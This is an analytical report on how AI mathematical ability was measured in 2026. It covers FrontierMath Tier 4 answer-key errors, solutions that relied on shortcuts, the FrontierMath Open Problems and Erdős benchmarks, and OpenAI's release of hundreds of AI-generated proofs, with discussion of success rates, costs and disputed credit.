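All of this assumes that a model marked wrong really was wrong. At launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. By the time of Burnham's study, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, so his 10% allowance for errors looked cautious.

Early signs of trouble with the benchmark appeared in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grading program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, and so did one of the public samples from the lower tiers. Several models had correctly answered the public problem as written, but Epoch AI had marked them wrong.

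OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. According to 量子位, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked the results. In May, Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released the corrected version on 12 June, after fixing 135 problems and removing 12, a total of 147 of the 350 problems (42%).

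Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have been credited with as few as 29 of the 48 private problems in the first version, or 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solved problems would then have been 62% of the highest possible score. This is the extreme case, because some errors may have been too small to change the answer, but errors in the test could still explain a large part of the apparent gap.

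An AI model used to look for errors is most likely to flag problems where its answer differs from the official one, so a careless reviewer could replace correct answers with the model's incorrect ones. The human review was meant to prevent this.

The audit badly weakens the estimate that 20% of FrontierMath was out of reach. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly on every attempt still scores zero, so pass@N levels off just as it would if the problem were too hard. Burnham's ten problems are ambiguous evidence for the same reason, since he picked them from the ones no model had solved, which were the most likely to contain fatal errors.

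His ceiling left 30% of the problems unsolved, and the review flagged fatal errors in about a third. Errors could therefore account for the entire 30%, but we can't tell from the totals how many of the unsolved problems were faulty, and some were surely just difficult. The pooled figure of 57% is more reliable, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer by chance.

Comparisons between models also hold up fairly well, since every model faced the same faulty problems. But the old scores overstated how far AI still had to go. Someone who saw 38% in March 2026 would have thought that AI was still failing most of Tier 4, when some of those failures were due to faulty problems.

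The corrections also make it harder to interpret records as Burnham does. A problem recorded as first solved after June 2026 may be one that earlier models also solved without getting credit. Only first solutions to unchanged problems are clear evidence of a new ability.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Even a perfect test of this kind would reward some solutions that its authors didn't intend. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggests that it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Finding it was useful, as it would be for a human researcher, but the solution is much weaker evidence that the model could do the work itself, which the problem was meant to test.

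Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, had a similar experience. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved one of his problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. He accepted the solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues more broadly that contests with whole-number answers usually require different skills from proofs or mathematical research. Its example is the AIME, where the main idea tends to be obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating quickly and correctly.

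Tier 4 is a much better test than the AIME, and some of its problem writers were impressed by the models' solutions. Joel Hass, a topologist, responded to GPT-5.2 Pro's solution by suggesting a harder version of his problem, which the model also solved. The number theorist Ken Ono generally liked the solution to his problem, though he found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. A model that skips the proof can also get a well-chosen problem wrong. One writer thought models kept failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and the truth was more subtle.

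By September 2026, shortcuts were a weaker explanation for the scores. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was one of Pantone's, and he said GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The bigger difference from research is how the problems come about. Before a model sees a Tier 4 problem, a mathematician has chosen the question, found a method that works and established that the answer fits into a short program. Researchers often don't know whether their question has an answer, or whether anyone has the tools to find it. GPT-6 Astra got 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems right, but solved only two of the 68 previously unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

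## Testing AI on unsolved mathematics

In the week of the 2025 gold medals, Daniel Litt pointed out that IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while high-quality research takes months or years (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He called the medals immensely impressive but did not think they clearly showed that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said the obstacles, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, also kept AI from doing many other jobs, and that some or all of these obstacles might soon be overcome.

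### Plenty of knowledge, few ideas

By January 2026, AI had solved a few open problems, meaning questions that no human had answered. On Epoch AI's podcast, Litt put these at the level of an easy or middling IMO problem. The models had surprised him by learning to apply known techniques reliably, but he hadn't seen one invent a technique, make an interesting new definition or build a theory. He routinely asked them for ideas on deep open problems, but could hardly remember getting an idea worth pursuing. Terence Tao estimated at about the same time that AI could solve 1% to 2% of open problems with minimal human help because they were simple enough, according to The Decoder.

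Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* had reached a similar view of the model in October 2025. Google commissioned the report, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Two mathematicians tried the model on their own work and found it helpful. It caught a logical error in Dan Romik's graduate textbook and wrote him a useful survey of a famous open problem, but offered no original ideas for solving it. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and in six cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the cited result.

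The report also compares Deep Think's results with ratings of the FrontierMath problems, whose writers had scored each one from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the creativity rating made little difference (−0.09).

Litt explained this kind of result by saying that a person often has to discover an intermediate fact, whereas a model trained on the literature may be able to recall it. The same problem would then test reasoning in people but mostly knowledge in models. The statistics support his explanation only mildly, because all three correlations are weak and the writers had no common standard for their ratings.

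Deep Think's ten attempts at the snail problem from the 2024 IMO show more clearly the risk of checking only answers. It gave the right answer, three, in four of the attempts, each time with completely wrong reasoning.

Litt had also made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's creators. He gave 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. On the podcast, he still put his chance of losing at 25% or a little higher. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) shows that by February he expected to lose.

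### Checking an answer that nobody knows

In May 2026, Burnham declared the usual design of reasoning tests obsolete. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes that design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours. Burnham suggested dropping at least one of these features. Test designers could use pictures, set much longer tasks or accept answers that people have to judge. They could also set tasks that no human expert can do. In mathematics, such tasks can still be easy to grade, because some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which experts could solve, was saturated four months later.

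In January, Epoch AI had launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a test that began with 14 problems mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The contributors took the problems from their own research areas and rated how much a solution would matter, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". According to Epoch AI, the contributors estimated that the best-suited mathematician would need from one week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving a problem, though many warned that these guesses might be worthless.

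One problem, which Epoch AI added in February, shows how the checking works. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. This one has four rows:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

The problem is to find one with 668 rows. A program can check a proposed grid almost instantly, since there are only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare. But there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill in the grid, so finding a solution requires some mathematical idea about where to look.

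Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the model submits a program, and Epoch AI runs it on numbers for which nobody knows a construction and searching for one would take too long. Success is strong evidence of a general method but doesn't prove that the method always works.

This approach leaves out most of mathematics, where the goal is usually to prove a general statement. The object may also not exist, or may be too large for the program to check. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so failing to solve those problems doesn't count against a model.

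### From no solutions to disputed credit

In the first tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions of the problems with known answers, but they solved none of the real ones and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open. In March, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none either. The model made new observations about one problem, but the contributor had expected them and thought them fairly uninteresting.

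Later that month, two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the same model to solve one of the problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* identifies it as a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Epoch AI then gave three other models four attempts each in a new testing program. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 once. GPT-5.4 Pro could therefore already solve the problem when Epoch AI reported that it had solved nothing. A model may fail only because the testers didn't give it enough attempts or the right setup.

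In July, Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed Brian's, having decided that it wasn't notable enough. It had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution in March, for a similar reason. These removals are awkward for a test meant to record how interesting problems are before anyone solves them. At launch, Epoch AI had listed the caveats it might attach to future solutions, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later, but the list didn't include a problem seeming less interesting in hindsight. The decisions may well have been right, but if Epoch AI reconsiders a problem's importance only after AI solves it, the record will understate what AI has done.

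Two stronger results followed in August. An Anthropic researcher reported that three people and Claude had solved the Hadamard problem, which Epoch AI provisionally marked as solved by AI. Huang and colleagues solved the Mathieu group M23 problem, which asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular, very rare kind of symmetry. Contributors had classed a solution as a major advance. In January, Litt had said the problem would surely be solved if the US government spent a substantial part of its mathematics budget on it.

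Epoch AI marked M23 as solved by humans because it credited AI only if AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. One member of the team said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where people direct the work but probably would not have succeeded without AI. It recommends counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. This approach is sensible for measuring what AI makes possible, but it is not very informative about what a model can do alone.

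### Bloom's 68 problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, tests AI on unsolved mathematics problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 by him or closely associated with him. Of the 652 still open in August, Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human had produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

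Adamczewski and Bloom built the test in response to five objections to the successes that AI companies announce. They took four from a lecture by Tao and added the last themselves:

1. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what they spent.
3. Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model towards the solution.
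4. Some or all of the solution may already be in the literature.
5. Nobody compares different models on the same problems.

The fourth objection has a precedent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had only found existing solutions that Bloom's website didn't list.

In FrontierMath Erdős, each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, only mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It must write its proof or disproof of the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that it has proved or disproved the exact statement. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

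GPT-6 Astra also disproved Problem 1 during this run, but doing so cost $405, so it didn't count. The problem, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number in a set can be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that no such fraction exists.

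In further attempts with bigger budgets and different setups, it proved two more conjectures, for a total of five. One of them, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links between them contains every tree with k points, where k is at most n. A tree is a connected network without loops.

The proof calculates one total in two ways. For each ordering of the n points, it counts the points linked to the first point, then adds these counts over all orderings. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each link has two ends and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orderings. But if some tree with k points is missing from the network, induction shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. It follows that m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links contains every tree with k points.

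Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It is much closer to the creative proof Burnham hoped for in 2025 than to the grinding he saw in AlphaProof's work. Still, Adamczewski and Bloom caution that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

Because the test requires proofs in Lean, the scores underestimate mathematical ability. An OpenAI model's most celebrated Erdős solution took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't include. A model that found such a proof during the test might well use up its budget before it could translate the proof into Lean.

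### Hundreds of results at once

That 18-page proof appeared in May 2026, ten months after the IMO gold medals. It disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows barely faster than n. The model proved that, for some fixed d > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+d) such pairs. In comments published by OpenAI, the combinatorialist Noga Alon said he thought every mathematician in the area had considered the problem. He called the solution an outstanding achievement and praised its clever use of algebraic number theory.

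In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI released a much larger set of papers on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers by problem into 372 groups. The success rate was therefore about 9%, including partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the problems tried. Another 27% settled special cases, and 42% of the 372 came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

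One of the results concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶ to roughly 10¹⁴, compared with roughly 10⁸ if the full hypothesis is true.

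The release answers some of the five objections. It gives the number of problems tried, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for human steering. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, and the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure. No other model was tested on the same 4,000 problems, so the release can't show how far ahead of other models this one was.

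### How 3% and 372 fit together

A low success rate produces many discoveries if the list of problems is long enough. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 2 in 68, or about 3%, a model that tried 4,000 equally hard problems would solve about 118, at a cost of up to $1.2 million. If Epoch AI had announced only those 118 solutions, they would have looked revolutionary. The 3% rate is also uncertain, because two successes in 68 problems are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

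Whether failures are reported has an even bigger effect on the apparent cost. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the ten August solutions took about $2,000 of computing, or $200 each. The two successful attempts in Epoch AI's test cost a similar amount, $218 and $247. But the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, because the model failed on nearly everything else. All of Epoch AI's attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five solutions.

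Problem selection matters too, since Bloom deliberately picked hard problems, but it can't be the whole explanation. By 29 October, according to the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, 17 of the same 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. This 25% counts everyone's successes, with no limit on attempts or spending, so it is not a score for any one model. But it shows that a stronger model and looser conditions could solve far more of Bloom's list than the official test had suggested. Budget alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 each.

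Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that AI breakthroughs in mathematics were "real but still fairly uncommon". Its results supported this conclusion, which it explicitly limited to its own setup and budget. Within five weeks, the conclusion was out of date as a description of what the best unreleased models could do.

People chose the questions in both the benchmark and the release, so the 3% and 372 figures don't measure the ability to find the statements of crucial lemmas. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's remark that in his own work, finding these statements is often much harder than proving them.

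Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. According to the same article, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced two results on 20 November: a stronger Navier–Stokes solution, with Tristan Buckmaster, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

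In January, Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years by any means, and a proof came ten months later. He also predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously in that decade, which the Riemann proof doesn't clearly contradict. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.
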